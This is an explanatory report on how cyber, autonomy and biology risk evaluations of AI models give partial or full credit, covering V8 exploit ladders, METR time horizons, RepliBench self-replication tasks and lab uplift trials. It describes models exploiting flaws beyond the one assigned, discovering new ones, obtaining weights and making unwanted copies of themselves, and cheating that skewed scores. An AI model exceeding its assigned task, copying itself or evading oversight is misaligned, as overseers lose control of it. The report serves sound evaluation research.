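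Without guidance, the best models of 2024 solved only puzzles that the first human team had finished within 11 minutes. A summary page titled *Cybench* lists Anthropic's later results on 35 of the 40 puzzles. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 89% of its attempts, and both Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 100%. Opus 4.6 had 30 attempts at each puzzle, so it succeeded in all or nearly all of 1,050 runs. Cybench can no longer distinguish leading models, and there are few if any failures left to analyze with the subtasks.

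*AutoPenBench* (2024), a test of simulated break-ins, gives partial credit for milestones, some generic and some specific to the task. It also compares a fully autonomous agent with one that can get help from a person rather than from a fixed list of questions.

### A ladder of control

A flaw that crashes a program is mostly a nuisance, but one that lets an attacker run their own code can give them control of the whole machine. Lee and Brumley (2026) object in *ExploitBench* that many security tests treat a crash as success. They give a model a known flaw in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, and the official fix. Programs then check for 16 capabilities grouped into five levels, with each level making the next possible.

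The benchmark tests models on 41 flaws. Each model gets three runs per flaw, with up to 300 turns in each run. A turn is one round of thinking plus one use of a tool. The headline score counts a capability if the model demonstrated it in any of the three runs. The last two columns below give the number of flaws on which a model demonstrated at least one capability on that rung.

| Rung | Capabilities | Credit for all capabilities up to here | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
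|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the flawed code | 2 | 13% | 41 | 41 |
| Triggers the flaw | 3 | 31% | 27 | 37 |
| Gains limited control inside V8's sandbox | 4 | 56% | 13 | 35 |
| Reaches memory outside the sandbox | 5 | 88% | 2 | 21 |
| Redirects the program or runs its own code | 2 | 100% | 1 | 18 |

The rungs are less arbitrary than the steps of most tests, because each represents more power over the target. But if all 16 capabilities count equally, a model can earn 56% of the credit without leaving the sandbox, which confines damage to V8's own memory, and 94% without running its own code. On the flaws it fully exploited, Mythos Preview also earned the early credit quickly, gaining limited control within about 60 turns but needing 110 to 200 to finish.

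The counts also show where models stall. GPT-5.5 got out of the sandbox on only 2 of the 13 flaws where it had gained control inside. Over all the flaws, leaving the sandbox was also the hardest step for Mythos Preview, which succeeded on 21 of 35 (60%), compared with at least 86% at every other step. Lee and Brumley write that Mythos Preview met no such boundary, but they base this on the 21 flaws where it had already left the sandbox.

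Partial and complete success can move in opposite directions. In a second set of runs, Lee and Brumley sent the models occasional messages, such as a reminder to submit what they had. With these messages, GPT-5.5 reached the third rung on 22 flaws, up from 13, and Mythos Preview reached the fourth on 27, up from 21. But on the top rung, GPT-5.5 fell from one flaw to none and Mythos Preview from 18 to 16. These drops are small enough to be chance, but someone who looked only at the middle rungs would have concluded that the messages made both models more dangerous. *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (2026) sensibly reports the share of runs that reached the top two rungs as a separate figure.

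### A perfect score, and 39% on newer flaws

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses a variant of this score. OpenAI pools five runs per flaw and gives full credit if any of them ran the attacker's code. Otherwise, the credit is the share of the 16 capabilities that the five runs together demonstrated. The launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports 100% for Astra and 78.5% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

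Astra's score of 100% means that it fully exploited each of the 41 flaws at least once. In May, none of the eight public models that Lee and Brumley tested had fully exploited more than one, so this was a very large change in under four months. Sol's 78.5% is much harder to interpret because a model can earn 15 of the 16 points for a flaw without fully exploiting it. By arithmetic alone, Sol could have fully exploited anywhere from 0 to 32 flaws.

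OpenAI suspects that Astra's score is inflated because the model had seen old flaws in its training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead used a different one it recalled from 2024. Because of such concerns, OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026 (*Path to Astra*, 2026). On these, Astra scored 39.0% and Sol 5.5%. OpenAI attributes Sol's low score to the 300-turn limit and reports 11.5% for Sol with fewer limits, which would cut Astra's lead from sevenfold to a little over threefold.

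The drop from 100% to 39% isn't a reliable measure of how much of Astra's success came from memory, because the new test also differs in other ways. It gives credit only for running code, it includes official Chrome releases as well as V8 itself, and some of its flaws may be impossible to exploit fully. It also probably doesn't pool runs, since the share of 20 flaws exploited at least once would have to be a multiple of 5%, and 39% isn't. If 39% is Astra's average success per run, and its chance was the same on every flaw, pooling five independent runs would have raised the score to about 92%. Pooling would have added much less if Astra always succeeded on some flaws and never on others. The change in how runs are pooled could therefore explain most of the drop or almost none of it.

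Both tests also produced successes by unplanned routes. One route was recalling an old flaw, which shows little about a model's ability to exploit an unfamiliar one and wouldn't work on patched software. In the test on newer flaws, Astra found and exploited two previously unknown ones. This also departed from the task, but it is more worrying than the intended solution.

*ExploitGym* (2026), a larger benchmark that covers ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel, would not count either kind of success. A run gets credit only if the model captures a flag by running its own code and an AI judge confirms that it used the intended flaw. There is no partial credit. Under this rule, Astra scored 42.4% and Sol 30.3%. The rule works well for measuring whether a model can exploit a given flaw, but it would record an attack through a newly discovered flaw as a failure.

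### What does a rung mean for risk?

Lee and Brumley warn against treating their scores as the success rate of real attacks. A real attacker also needs a useful payload, has to get past security software and may not know which version the target is running. Their test also gives the model a known flaw and its fix, so even a model that reaches the top rung has completed only part of an attack. A lower rung can still matter if the user can do the rest, so the rung at which risk becomes serious depends on the user's skill.

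Whether two models look similar can depend on which level of progress is counted. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 includes a test on the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine, without the browser's own sandbox. Each model has 250 runs, and each run scores 0 for no progress, 0.5 for partial control or 1 for a working exploit. The average credit in the table can be calculated from the other two rows.

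| Score | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with at least partial control | 87.2% | 90.0% |
| Average credit | 69.8% | 89.2% |
| Runs with a working exploit | 52.4% | 88.4% |

The models are nearly equal on the first score, but Mythos 5 is far ahead on the last. Anthropic found the same pattern when it had models search open-source software for unknown flaws. Opus 5, Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 all earned some credit in about 80% of attempts, but they reached the top grade, full control of a program's execution, only 4, 13 and 17 times respectively. An evaluator who counted finding a flaw as a pass would have seen no progress from one model to the next.

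### Three pictures of GPT-6 Astra

Irregular tested Astra on three suites in September 2026. One of them, FrontierCyber, has 226 challenges on real, current software and hardware, with no planted flaws. Irregular groups them by how difficult it expects them to be.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |
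| All challenges | 15% (34 solved) | 38% (86 solved) |

The predicted difficulty levels didn't match the models' results. Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, and Astra did better on Hard than on Medium, which weakens any claim that a model "reaches Medium level". Both models failed every Elite challenge, but there were only seven. If Elite challenges were no harder than Hard ones, Astra would have had about a 3% chance of failing all seven, and Sol about a 27% chance. The failures are decent evidence that Elite challenges are harder than Hard ones for Astra, but weak evidence that they are for Sol.

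CyScenarioBench has ten long attack scenarios that require planning and recovery from setbacks. The third suite, Atomic Challenges, has 22 short tasks in three domains. The suites give very different impressions of how much Astra improved on Sol.

| Score | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Impression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average success on scenarios | 27% | 59% | "Success has doubled" |
| Scenarios with at least one success | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 | "Almost everything is within reach" |
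| Average success on evasion tasks | 51% | 52% | "Nothing has changed" |

If the average gives every scenario equal weight, the first two scores imply that Sol succeeded in 45% of its attempts at the six scenarios it solved at least once, and Astra in about 66% of its attempts at its nine. Astra therefore solved more scenarios and solved them more reliably, and the average combines both improvements.

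Some of the improvement in range may be luck. Astra solved at least three scenarios that Sol didn't, but according to Irregular, only one of Astra's nine was new to OpenAI's models, so another OpenAI model must already have solved at least two of the scenarios that Sol missed. Sol may have been worse at them, or it may have failed by chance in a small number of attempts.

Astra solved 20 of the 22 short tasks at least once, but its scores varied by domain. It scored 100% on attacking networks and on finding and exploiting flaws, but only 52% on evasion, which means avoiding detection. Both unsolved tasks must therefore involve evasion. The overall count doesn't show this weakness, which may matter more than the perfect scores in other domains when an attacker's target is alert.

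### How many attempts do developers count?

Wei and colleagues collected attempt counts from a period when developers commonly counted a CTF as solved if any attempt succeeded. The counts went as high as 30, for Anthropic. Anthropic's later Cybench results also used up to 30 attempts per puzzle, but they are averages, so the extra attempts made the estimate more precise without raising the score. Thirty attempts can therefore produce a very generous score or a strict one, depending on whether one success is enough or the results are averaged.

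By September 2026, OpenAI had retired its internal CTF suite and Anthropic had retired CyberGym, which tests whether models can reproduce known flaws, because models had saturated them. There is still no common convention for giving credit in the benchmarks that replaced them.

| Developer and test | What the developer reports |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, ExploitBench | Capabilities pooled over five runs |
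| Anthropic, ExploitBench | Mean capabilities per run, capabilities pooled over three runs, and number of full exploits |
| OpenAI, SRE-Bench (analysing compiled programs) | pass@1 and pass@4 |
| Google DeepMind, Big Sleep evaluation (finding flaws) | pass@1 |

The Google entry comes from Google DeepMind (2026). OpenAI's and Anthropic's pooled scores on ExploitBench aren't directly comparable, because a model has more chances to demonstrate each capability in five runs than in three. Anthropic's reporting is the most useful of these because it includes several scores. Mythos 5.1 averaged 11.80 of the 16 capabilities (74%) in its ordinary runs. It produced a full exploit in 222 of 410 runs (54%), counting both ordinary runs and those in which it was encouraged to continue. The full-exploit rate shows that the model often finishes, which a pooled score can't show.

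Reporting scores at two values of k also shows how much retrying helps. On SRE-Bench, Sol solved 55.9% of tasks in one attempt and 68.7% within four. If every task had been equally hard and the attempts independent, four attempts would have raised the score to 96%. Sol evidently failed repeatedly at the same tasks, so an attacker would have gained only a little by retrying. Astra solved 88.0% in one attempt and 99.2% within four.

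### Do high scores predict multi-step attacks?

Cybench scores poorly predicted which models could finish The Last Ones, a cyber range. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview both solved the Cybench puzzles essentially every time, but only Mythos Preview ever finished the range. Once models reach the top of a CTF suite, their scores don't reflect differences that matter in a longer attack.

A low score on a hard exploit test can also mislead, by making a model look less capable of other attacks than it is. GPT-5.5 failed to run its own code through any of the 41 V8 flaws in Lee and Brumley's main ExploitBench runs, but it finished The Last Ones range at least once in ten attempts. The range evidently did not require breaking into a heavily protected browser engine. An evaluator who used the ExploitBench result to rule out attacks on small company networks would have been wrong.

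In tests by one company, Irregular, Sol averaged 94% on short network attacks, 85% on finding and exploiting flaws and 51% on evasion, but only 27% on full scenarios. If a full scenario required one independent success of each kind, Sol's expected score would be about 41%. The same calculation gives 52% for Astra, which scored 59%. Multiplying short-task scores therefore does not reliably predict full-scenario results, since it overestimated Sol's score and slightly underestimated Astra's.

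The two models scored almost the same on evasion, so it can't explain the difference between them. Astra gained only 6 and 15 percentage points on the other short tasks, compared with 32 on the scenarios. Small gains per task can add up over a long attack. Astra may also be better at planning and recovering from mistakes, which the short tasks barely test. Anthropic added CyScenarioBench to its own tests in July 2026, alongside range tests by AISI, so its cyber assessments no longer depend on short tasks alone.

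## How do tests of autonomous work give credit?

Carrying out a long cyber attack is one example of working for hours or days without human help. Evaluators test this more general ability with software projects, AI research problems and simplified versions of self-replication. METR's time horizon gives credit only for finished tasks. AISI's RepliBench scores the parts of a job separately, and METR's RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems, grades the quality of the result. In 2024, Google DeepMind tried to estimate from partial progress how often a model would finish.

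### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR first times paid professionals in software, machine learning and security as they attempt each task, usually with the same instructions and tools as the models. The length of the task is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. This leaves out failed attempts, which are common. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reports that people succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts at tasks of a minute or more. Leaving out the failures probably makes the hardest tasks look shorter than they are. If nobody has completed a task under timed conditions, a researcher estimates its length.

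Each model then attempts each task several times (eight in the original study, six now), and METR turns every score into a pass or a fail. Finally, it fits a logistic curve to each model's results. For a task that takes a person time t,

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here h is the 50% time horizon, because the chance is one half when t equals h. The slope β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

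h × ((1 − p)/p)^(1/β),

which for 80% is h × (1/4)^(1/β). The table shows three invented models that all have a 50% horizon of two hours.

| Slope β | 80% horizon | 90% horizon | Success on an eight-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60 minutes | 40 minutes | 6% |
| 1 | 30 minutes | 13 minutes | 20% |
| 0.6 | 12 minutes | 3 minutes | 30% |

The model with the flattest curve is the least reliable on short tasks but the most likely to complete a very long one. Real models can have curves this flat. In March, METR (2026) estimated the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and its figures imply an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes. The 80% horizon is therefore about a tenth of the 50% horizon, which corresponds to a slope of about 0.6.

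The 50% and 80% horizons aren't separate measurements, because only two numbers describe the whole curve. METR demonstrated this by changing Opus 4.6's record so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, but the 50% horizon, which is the headline figure, fell from 12 hours to 9 even though the results were strictly better. Occasional failures on very easy tasks had flattened the original curve, and a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length.

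Horizons at higher success rates would be more relevant to a plan that allows only one attempt, but METR can't measure them. According to METR (2026), measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 very varied tasks at each length, with almost no faulty ones. If faulty tasks kept every model's score below 98%, every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

A model with a two-hour horizon may always succeed on some two-hour tasks and always fail on others, rather than having an even chance on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying would help an attacker only with the mixed third. The horizon measures the difficulty of the work, not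 how long the model runs, since models usually finish much faster than people.

### What the pass mark does to unfinished work

Some of METR's tasks have only two outcomes, but others are scored between 0 and 1. For most of these, the pass mark is the target score that the human testers were trying to reach. Any lower score counts as a complete failure. Suppose the pass mark is 0.8 and two models each attempt a task eight times.

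| Scores in eight runs | Average score | Runs that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 every time | 0.70 | 0 of 8 |
| 1.0 four times, 0 four times | 0.50 | 4 of 8 |

The first model gets no more credit than one that never started. If the pass mark were 0.7, the first model would pass every time and the second would still pass half the time.

METR also calculated horizons from the original scores, without converting them to pass or fail. This gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a 50% horizon of nearly two hours, about twice the usual estimate. METR thinks pass-or-fail scoring loses useful information about eight-hour tasks. It also thinks using the original scores overstates ability, because averaging half marks is easier than matching a person half the time.

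A pass can also overstate a model's ability. METR found in later work that models do substantially worse when reviewers judge their output as a whole than when automatic tests score it. A single mistake rarely causes failure in these tasks, and none of them involve opponents, so a long time horizon is weak evidence that a model could operate for that long against people trying to stop it.

For dangerous capabilities, the larger problem is that METR sets the pass mark by what people achieve rather than by what would cause harm. Malicious software that is slow or badly written might fail a professional standard and still work. A program could also meet most of its specification but be useless to an attacker because it lacks one essential function. The pass mark for a dangerous task should depend on whether a flawed or incomplete result could still cause harm.

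### A measure near its limit

In January, METR (2026) expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. But it had timed people on only five of those 31, so the lengths of the rest are estimates. METR later found that about 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length.

Estimates for the strongest models are now very imprecise. Understanding AI, a newsletter, reported that METR's interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. A few tasks can change an estimate a lot. Excluding publicly available tasks cut Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to about 7, mainly because the model had done very well on a handful of public research problems. METR had no evidence that those successes were undeserved.

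When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its suite can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. In June, its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended so heavily on how it treated cheating that METR considered no figure robust. The measure can still show that a model completes many day-long software tasks, but not whether its limit is two days or two weeks. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* instead uses evidence from inside AI companies, including how much AI is speeding up their own research.

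Equal ratios between time horizons don't represent equal progress either. Nguyen and Fithian replaced METR's straight-line relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve, and found that tasks that take humans 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for models. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

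Results also don't carry over between kinds of work. METR found time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software, so a long time horizon on software tasks doesn't show that a model could do everything a harmful project requires.

### AISI's time horizon for cyber tasks

AISI applies METR's method to its suite of short, self-contained cyber tasks, with three main differences. It reports the 80% horizon, limits each run to 2.5 million tokens, and uses expert estimates for almost two-thirds of task lengths. In AISI's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes.

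The low token limit keeps results comparable over time and helps preserve the failures needed for a logistic curve to show where success falls off. Even with the limit, Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks every time, and GPT-5.5 always solved five of them. Without the limit, GPT-5.5 always solved the sixth too, and success rates were so high that AISI couldn't calculate a horizon.

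The token limit makes the measure unsuitable for ruling out a capability, because an attacker can buy more tokens. The horizon also leaves out AISI's cyber ranges, because AISI had only two. Completing 31 of the 32 steps of The Last Ones, or even all of them, would therefore not raise a model's horizon.

### RepliBench and the parts of self-replication

A model that could copy itself to other computers and keep the copies running would be hard to shut down. Testing the whole process in the real world would mean letting a model acquire money, take its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from its developer, and start copies that might be impossible to stop. RepliBench, which AISI published in April 2025, therefore tests simplified parts of the process separately. Its 86 tasks form 20 families in four domains: obtaining money and computing power, obtaining the weights, setting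 up a copy on another machine, and keeping it running.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the best of the five models in the original tests. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports that the model's pass@10 score was above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, and on 9 of the 20 when only the hardest version of each family was counted. A model can reach 50% on this measure while failing most of its runs, since a 7% chance of success per run gives it about a 50% chance of at least one success in ten independent runs.

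AISI later tracked 11 of the 20 families by average success rate, which gives no extra credit for retries. The best model of early 2023 scored below 5%, and two models scored above 60% by summer 2025. AISI reported that the strongest models did best at obtaining money and computing power and struggled to set up copies and keep them running. Because the average combines all the tasks, it could keep rising while the later parts remained a bottleneck.

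If a model needed one success in each of the four domains, with a 60% chance each time and no retries, it would get through all four about 13% of the time, so a 60% score on the parts doesn't mean a 60% chance of replicating. The true chance could be lower than 13%, because the real tasks are harder than AISI's versions and the model would have to avoid detection throughout. It could also be higher, because the model might be able to retry, or replace one method of getting money with another. A high score on every part makes it hard to argue that a model can't replicate, but evaluators would need a test that joins the parts to show that it can.

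Other researchers have run more of the process as a single task on machines they control. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* describes a 2025 test in which an open model, Qwen2.5-32B, copied itself in 70% of attempts when it had direct access to the target machine. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports 40% for the same size of model in a different environment. It also reports 0% for a smaller Qwen2.5 model and 100% for a larger one, and proposes treating 40% as an early warning. The 32B model would just meet that threshold in one test and far exceed it in the other, so such a threshold means little unless it also specifies the test.

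*SOCK* (2025), another benchmark of replication in a controlled setting, found that models succeeded in 65% of model-task combinations. By then, many models could evidently copy files to a machine that was already available. Much of RepliBench covers other abilities, such as passing the identity checks of financial services or buying computing power.

Whether a model would copy itself without being told to is a separate question. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) tested over 20 AI agents under realistic workloads and measured how often, and by how much, they made more copies than they should have. It concludes that success on replication tasks is a poor guide to this risk. A weaker model might make unwanted copies more often than a highly capable one.

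### Google DeepMind's estimates of very small chances

When Google DeepMind tested early Gemini models for self-proliferation in 2024, the models usually failed to complete the whole task. Ten failures aren't enough to tell a 5% chance of success from one in a million. To learn more from the unfinished runs, Phuong and colleagues ran the model from a prepared starting point at each milestone and measured how much human help it needed to finish.

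To measure the help, they had the model propose several possible actions, from which a human expert picked the best. Suppose an expert picks one of eight proposals at each of three points where the model is stuck, and the model then finishes. If it had chosen at random among its own proposals, it would have made the same three choices with probability

(1/8)³ = 1/512.

The method uses a run in which the model had help to estimate the model's chance of finishing the task alone. It also measures the help in bits. Each choice among eight options is worth three bits, so three such choices count as nine. One assisted run can yield an estimate that would otherwise take hundreds of unassisted runs.

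However, the calculation assumes that only the expert's choice would have worked. If any of four proposals would have been good enough each time, the true chance was (1/2)³, or one in eight, and the estimate was 64 times too low. Højmark and colleagues found in 2024 that the method did underestimate success, and more severely than the milestone method. In a safety test, underestimating success is worse than overestimating it because it makes a capable model look safe.

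The approach suited a time when models almost never finished a task. By 2025, Google DeepMind had moved to other tests, including RE-Bench for Gemini's ability to do AI research and tests of whether a model could avoid oversight. For replication, evaluators now have RepliBench's separate parts and the controlled tests of copying, where models succeed often enough for evaluators to count successes directly. The amount of help a model needs is still worth recording, even if it gives a poor estimate of the chance of success without help.

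### RE-Bench, where work is never quite finished

RE-Bench originally contained seven AI research problems, each meant to take an expert about eight hours. Most have no final answer and are judged by how good the result is, such as how fast a program runs or how often a chatbot wins comparisons. The benchmark converts results to a common scale, where the solution the model starts with scores 0 and an expert's strong reference solution scores 1. Scores can exceed 1.

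When the goal is speed, the scale uses the logarithm of the running time. If the starting program takes 100 seconds and the reference takes 25, a model that gets the time down to 50 seconds scores

(ln 100 − ln 50) / (ln 100 − ln 25) = 0.5.

The agent's program runs twice as fast as the original, while the reference solution runs four times as fast. Partial credit is easier to defend here than on a simulated attack, because a program that runs twice as fast is useful in itself.

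Models can divide a fixed amount of time among several attempts and keep the best result. Thirty-two hours could be split into four attempts of eight hours or 64 of half an hour. This best-of-k score is realistic for research, where a team can usually measure which version is best and discard the others.

In the original comparison from 2024, whether AI agents or human experts scored higher depended on the total time allowed per task. With two hours, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the best agent. The agents made quick early progress, while the experts gained more from extra time. The experts could use AI tools, which may have raised their scores. Their 32-hour result combined separate attempts, so it doesn't describe one person working for 32 hours.

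To calculate its time horizon, METR turns RE-Bench scores into passes and fails. A model passes if it matches the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. In early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed 4% of the time and OpenAI's o3 passed 40%. A year later, Opus 4.6 passed between 86% and 100% of its runs on each of the four RE-Bench problems that its predecessor, Opus 4.5, had not mastered. The pass rate on these problems can hardly rise further, but the graded score still could, because a model can keep improving on the human result.

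### What does 90% of a job earn?

If a model completed the first nine of a job's ten equal parts in every run but always failed the last, the four methods would give very different results.

| Method | Result for this model |
|---|---|
| METR's time horizon | 0% success on the task, or 100% if nine parts are enough to pass |
| RepliBench | 90%, if each part is a separate task |
| Google DeepMind's milestones | Nine milestones passed, and at most about a 28% chance of finishing after ten failures at the last |
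| RE-Bench | About 0.9, if the unfinished result works and is 90% as good as the reference |

RepliBench's approach would also give 90% to a model that fails each part one time in ten, at random. That model would finish the whole job in about 35% of runs (0.9^10), while the first model would never finish it. METR's method would give the two models different scores, but it would score the first the same as a model that achieves nothing.

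Under Google DeepMind's method, the estimate depends on what kind of help gets the model past the last part. If an expert only has to pick one of the model's eight proposals, the model's estimated chance of finishing alone is one in eight. If none of the proposals would work, choosing among them gives no estimate, but the milestone results would still show that the last part is the obstacle.

The ranking of the two models can also reverse when a person helps. If the person can do the tenth part, the first model goes from never finishing to always finishing, while the second only improves from 35% to 39% (0.9^9). A developer should therefore regard the second model as more dangerous when it acts alone, but the first as more dangerous when its user can do the tenth part.

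## What does uplift at each stage measure?

Uplift studies compare people with and without a model, so their results can differ greatly from the model's own score. A model that completes nothing by itself, for instance because the work must be done by hand in a laboratory, can still help its user past the stage where most people fail. A model with high scores on the easy stages may give almost no uplift, because its user would have passed them anyway.

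### Why the weakest stage matters most

Suppose a harmful project has four stages, and a person without AI gets through them with chances of 0.9, 0.8, 0.05 and 0.5. The chance of finishing is

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.018,

or 1.8%. Different kinds of help from a model would change it as follows.

| Help from the model | Average stage score | Chance of finishing | Multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
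| None | 0.56 | 1.8% | – |
| Stages 1 and 2 become certain | 0.64 | 2.5% | 1.4 |
| 0.20 added to stage 4 | 0.61 | 2.5% | 1.4 |
| 0.20 added to stage 3 | 0.61 | 9.0% | 5 |
| 0.20 added to stages 3 and 4 | 0.66 | 12.6% | 7 |

Adding 0.20 to the score at either stage 3 or stage 4 raises the average stage score by the same amount, but it multiplies the chance of finishing by 5 at stage 3 and by only 1.4 at stage 4. Help that brings both easy stages to a perfect score raises the average more than either of these changes, but it also multiplies the chance of finishing by only 1.4.

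Raising the chance at one stage from p to p + u multiplies the overall chance by 1 + u/p, so the same u raises the overall chance by a larger factor where p is small. Help at one stage can multiply the overall chance by at most 1/p, which is 20 at stage 3 and 2 at stage 4. Gains at different stages multiply, so help at both stages multiplies the overall chance by 5 × 1.4 = 7.

This calculation multiplies the pass rates of the stages, which can differ, to get the completion rate. It assumes that the stages come one after another, that nobody can skip one, that each person gets one try at each, and that people who pass one stage are no more likely than others to pass the next. Real projects can break all of these assumptions.

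People differ in ability, for example. Suppose evaluators test each stage separately, and the 5% who pass stage 3 are experts who would pass every other stage too. Then 5% of people would finish, not 1.8%, and help at stage 4 would add nothing, because everyone who reaches it would pass without help.

A person may also find a way round a stage. If another route past stage 3 works 40% of the time, independently of the usual one, the chance that at least one route works is

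0.05 + 0.40 − 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.43.

Adding 0.20 to the usual route would raise this to 0.55, which multiplies the chance of finishing by 1.3 instead of 5. Retries have a similar effect. With ten independent tries at stage 3, a person would pass 40% of the time without the model and 94% of the time with it, or 2.4 times as often. So if a bottleneck is easier to pass than the evaluator thinks, the overall danger is greater but the model's contribution to it is smaller.

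### Trials of written plans

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports an early trial that scored uplift by stage. The participants were 50 biology experts and 50 students. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. The experts' version of GPT-4 didn't refuse dangerous questions. Everyone wrote answers to five tasks, one for each stage from the initial idea to release. Graders scored the answers for accuracy from 1 to 10 without knowing who had GPT-4. Anyone who missed a basic step got no credit for the more advanced steps that depended on it.

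Access to GPT-4 raised the average accuracy score by 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 for students. Neither rise was statistically significant, and with 100 people the trial could have detected only very large effects. An average gain of 0.88 could mean that everyone improved slightly, or that about one person in ten went from the lowest score to the highest, which would be much more worrying. OpenAI therefore also counted the people who scored at least 8. On almost every task, more people reached that score with GPT-4 than without it, but these differences weren't significant either.

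Multiplying these five scores doesn't give the chance of finishing a project. A mark out of ten isn't a probability, and each task involved a different biological agent and process, so the tasks don't form one project. The tasks also tested only what people could write down.

Anthropic ran a smaller but longer trial in 2025, in which people planned how to acquire a biological weapon. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan. One group had basic internet resources, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric of the key steps.

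In a small study, scoring plans on a rubric gives more information than recording only whether each plan passes. If 5 of 10 people passed with a model and 2 of 10 passed without it, a gap at least that large in either direction would occur 35% of the time even if the model had no effect. But a rubric gives partial credit, so a plan can score highly and still contain a mistake that would stop the project.

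Anthropic's wider testing of Claude Opus 4 found that combination. The Stack quotes the company as saying that experts who probed the model saw substantially greater risk in certain parts of the pathway, but also "critical errors that would have prevented real-world success for many actors". This can happen if the model gives good help at some stages and bad advice at another. A user who could spot the errors might still succeed. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team*, the company tightened its safeguards because it could no longer confidently rule out uplift to people with basic technical training.

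A model can make a much larger difference on short written questions. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to AI raised novices' accuracy on biology questions and coding tasks from about 5% to over 17%. (The paper's headline figure of 4.16 appears to be a ratio of odds, while accuracy rose a little over threefold.) On one virology test, the average score rose from 0.051 to 0.277. Answering a question is a small part of any real project, though.

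### A trial in a real laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI also helps with physical work. They are mostly from Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts. In summer 2025, they gave 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory. All the novices could use the internet, and a random half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers.

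The participants got goals but no instructions, and could try each of five tasks as often as they liked. Three core tasks (growing cells, assembling DNA and making a harmless virus) together represented the essential path to producing a virus. Except for growing cells, the single-task success rates in the table are derived from the ratios and differences that Hong and colleagues report.

| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and AI | Ratio |
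|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% | 1.05 |
| Growing cells (core) | 55% | 69% | 1.25 |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% | 0.85 |
| Making a harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% | 1.54 |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | 1.58 |
| **All three core tasks** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** | **0.79** |

The last row shows the trial's main result. Without AI, 5 of 76 people completed the core tasks, and with it, 4 of 77 did. None of the differences in the table is statistically significant. The difference for growing cells came closest to significance, and it was significant among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions (80% against 62.5%).

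Completing "all three core tasks" means passing three separate tests, not carrying one project from start to finish. The tasks used unrelated materials, which the laboratory supplied, and did not include acquiring materials or setting up a laboratory. The completion rate for a real project would probably be lower.

The results for individual tasks suggest why more success at some stages didn't produce more completions. People had to succeed at growing cells before they could attempt the virus, so anyone who made the virus had passed two of the three core tasks. Fourteen people with AI and nine without it made the virus, but ten of the 14 failed to assemble the DNA, compared with four of the nine. The models often gave participants wrong DNA sequences and materials for that task. These numbers are small enough for luck to matter, but they fit the four-stage example, where help at one stage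 achieves little if people fail at another.

They also show that multiplying the success rates of separate tasks can be badly misleading. If success at assembling DNA had been independent of success at making the virus, 2.2% of the internet group and 2.8% of the AI group would have passed all three tasks, an uplift of 1.3. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%, and the trial found no uplift. Evidently, able or persistent people tended to pass several tasks, and people who left early usually failed several.

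Step scores were more favourable to AI. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of them, all except the last step of assembling DNA. The 21 results aren't independent, because people who got further at the start of a task also count at the later steps they reached. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further.

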